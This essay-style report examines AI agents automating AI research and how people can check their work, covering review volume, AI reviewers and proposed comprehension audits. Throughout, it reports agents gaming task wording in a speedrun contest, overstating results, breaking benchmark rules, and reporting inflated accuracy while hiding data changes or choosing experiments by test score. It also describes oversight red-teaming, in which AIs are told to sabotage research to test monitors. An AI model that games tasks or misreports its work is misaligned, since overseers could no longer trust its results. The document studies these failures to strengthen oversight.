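In later work, Anthropic had agents look for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear. Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between a model's original safety results and perfect ones. For example, raising a result from 60% to 90% closes three quarters of the gap. The agents' methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. The best one also made the model safer in a separate audit that used longer conversations, and it worked on a model 4.5 times as large. These further tests are valuable because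 a method that only improved results on the original benchmarks might have failed them. But people chose the failures and the tests, so the results don't show whether agents could have identified the right things to measure.

Agents can fall short even when their work can be scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

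The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. This was immediately clear from the measured scores, but a reader of the personas paper would have had no such scores to compare with the text.

Prime Intellect had agents compete to speed up the training of a small language model. Some models chose experiments and interpreted noisy results much better than others. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

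### How often agents cheat

An agent working towards a score can raise it dishonestly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result so far (the "state of the art", or SOTA), but it also exploited the wording of the task in ways that defeated the task's purpose.

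Cheating is easiest to count when the rule is precise. PaperBench forbade agents to use the original code for the papers they were replicating, or anyone else's replications. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and found 10 violations in 646 runs, or about 1.5%.

Even a rate that low adds up over a large project. If an agent had a 1.5% chance of breaking a rule on each task, independent of the others, it would have about a 78% chance of breaking one at least once in 100 tasks. A search for web addresses would also miss other kinds of cheating, such as exploiting the wording of a task.

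### What the paper leaves out

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults that are hard to see in a finished paper. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that do research from the first idea to the written paper. They invented a task so that neither system could rely on remembered results. Each system had to build a classifier that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

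The first fault was choosing convenient benchmarks. Each system could pick four from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory chose without regard to difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82% of cases. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly when it had no information about the benchmarks. When it was given the best earlier score on each one, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

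The second was training on the test data. Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs after replacing the data with its own or using only part of it, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this.

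The third was reporting whichever measure of success looked better. The researchers offered two equally good measures and arranged the data so that one would come out lower. Neither system seemed to favour the one that looked better, but their choices were arbitrary. When the instructions listed one of the measures first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, but when they listed the other first, it usually reported both.

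The fourth was using test results to choose which experiment to report, which inflates the reported accuracy for the same reason that picking the best of 20 analyses does. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each project and swapped their test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept its original choice. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results before the swap, but did so 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%.

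These faults occur at different steps of a study like the one behind the two-point gain. A poor choice of benchmark occurs at step 2, a leak of test data at step 3, and a biased choice of experiments at step 5. Checkers can examine these steps only if they have a record of them.

To see how much the record helps, Luo and colleagues had a language model look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which had it. They planted some of the faults themselves, because the two systems rarely or never produced them. The reviewer first saw only the paper, and then the paper with the logs and code:

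| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the reviewer did about as well as chance. Given everything, including the logs and code, it found 78% of the faults but also wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If 10 of 100 papers had a fault, the reviewer would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 of the 90 sound ones. If a journal rejected every flagged paper, the share of faulty papers among those it accepted would fall from 10% to about 3%, but it would also reject nearly a third of the sound papers. Without the logs and code, the share would barely fall.

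Developers often don't publish the necessary records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with execution logs or the random seeds needed to reproduce a run. The final code may show how a system handled the test data, but not how many experiments it ran but did not report.

### More code and less comment

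AI companies already use agents for much of their research. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. At Anthropic, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development work, and it leads 26%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's model carried out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague prompt. The article also reports Anthropic's estimate that people make only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions".

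That percentage is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how important each decision was. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one early decision to settle on a weak approach did damage that hundreds of good coding decisions couldn't repair. People who make 5% of the decisions may still make the most important ones, or they may be approving plans they haven't thought about much. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

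Outsiders can't see how carefully people review code inside these companies, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026, using data from 224 organisations. The median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose from about 6,300 to 17,700 lines a quarter.

People still reviewed most of the changes. The share with at least one human review stayed around 80% for changes with no detectable AI use, and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use. This gap disappeared when projects with more contributors were given more weight. The share was much lower, at times below 30%, for accounts that submit changes in bulk, often with automated tools.

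The bigger change was in the rate of review comments, which was about four per 1,000 lines of code in early 2024. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes without detected AI use and 36% for changes with it. At these average rates, a typical contributor's code would have received roughly 25 comments a quarter in 2024 and 25 to 32 in 2026. Reviewers may therefore be doing about as much as before, while the amount of code has almost tripled.

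Comments measure attention only indirectly, since better code needs fewer of them and an AI reviewer may have raised the obvious problems first. The study also detects AI use only when a tool leaves a trace, so many of the changes in the other group probably involved AI too. Still, checking only that someone had approved every change would have revealed little of the decline in comments, because the share of changes with a human review stayed nearly the same.

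### Easy steps, too many of them

Each item in a PaperBench rubric is designed to take an expert less than 15 minutes to grade, but the average rubric has about 416 items, so grading a single attempt takes tens of hours. The researchers ran their agents 646 times, usually for no more than 12 hours. If experts needed 40 hours to grade each run, grading them all would take about 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one person. The AI judge could grade all the runs for at most about $43,000.

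Making each step easier doesn't solve this if it also adds steps. Some faults only appear when a checker compares two steps, such as the choice of images and the rule for removing test images from the training data. 416 items form more than 86,000 pairs, and someone has to know which of them to compare.

Relying on AI may also make people worse at checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI help. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they did not finish significantly faster on average.

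Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as a new bottleneck in science, since AI agents can propose ideas much faster than people can test them.

### AI reviewers as the answer to volume

AI reviewers can read everything, and they already find real problems. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the data were hand-picked. But they listed these among many minor complaints, and the research agents treated serious and minor ones alike. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognise good research or just reject everything, because every paper the reviewers saw was bad.

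Some of these weaknesses seem fixable. Luo and colleagues' reviewer improved greatly once it had the logs, and it was a small model from 2025, so current models may do considerably better. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. A reviewer that is a copy of the agent is likely to miss the same problems the agent misses, and an agent that can consult several reviewers may follow the most lenient one.

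AI reviewers therefore seem most useful for finding places where people should look. A reviewer might point out that a log contains 50 pairs of classifiers while the paper includes only five, and give the file and line. A person can confirm that in a minute. They would learn much less from an approval, since the reviewer may have missed something.

Developers can measure what reviewers miss by planting faults. Bodkin and colleagues describe *oversight red-teaming*, proposed by Chan and others, in which an organisation tells an AI system to sabotage its own research, for example by spoiling experiments, and sees whether its usual checks detect the sabotage. If AI reviewers catch 95% of such attempts, people have some basis for relying on them to detect similar sabotage. But the test covers only the kinds of sabotage that somebody thought to try.

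Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as a replacement for human understanding only if someone first makes a strong case that the replacement is safe. That standard is reasonable for changes to the systems that train and monitor powerful models, but applying it to every line of code would stop most of the work these companies now give to AI. Someone therefore has to decide which work people must understand and how to check that they do.

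### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. The object of the audit is a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, which may include hundreds of changes to the code. An audit has four main stages:

1. Independent auditors choose a contribution, at random or because of warning signs such as a fall in review comments. They study it without telling the people responsible.
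2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to catch up on work they never understood.
3. The contributors explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the contribution until its people understand it. Repeated failures lead to stricter limits on the whole unit.

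Someone must know each important aspect of the work, but no single person has to know them all. Contributors need to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field generally understands.

The proposal gives an invented example of a program that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes runs that stopped early. When an auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank above a finished one because of scores for tests that were never run, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although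 people had reviewed every change to the code.

Random audits have the same limits as random checks of single steps. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. A company could therefore discover that many of its staff no longer understand their work, but it would probably miss one badly understood change among thousands.

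Nobody has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. They admit that a pilot with few failures would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audits are too easy. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access would also have a reason to be lenient.

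Research can pass an audit and still be wrong. In another invented example, an engineer gets a strange result, repeats the test with a different random seed and on another machine, and reports only the second result. Under questioning, the engineer can't justify leaving out the first. The team still passes because the engineer understands what happened and made a mistake of scientific judgement, but the auditors recommend more careful analysis. By the same standard, researchers who reported only the five best of 50 pairs of classifiers might pass if they could explain exactly what they had done. The audit would at least record the other 45, so someone else could judge whether the two-point gain holds when all 50 pairs are counted.
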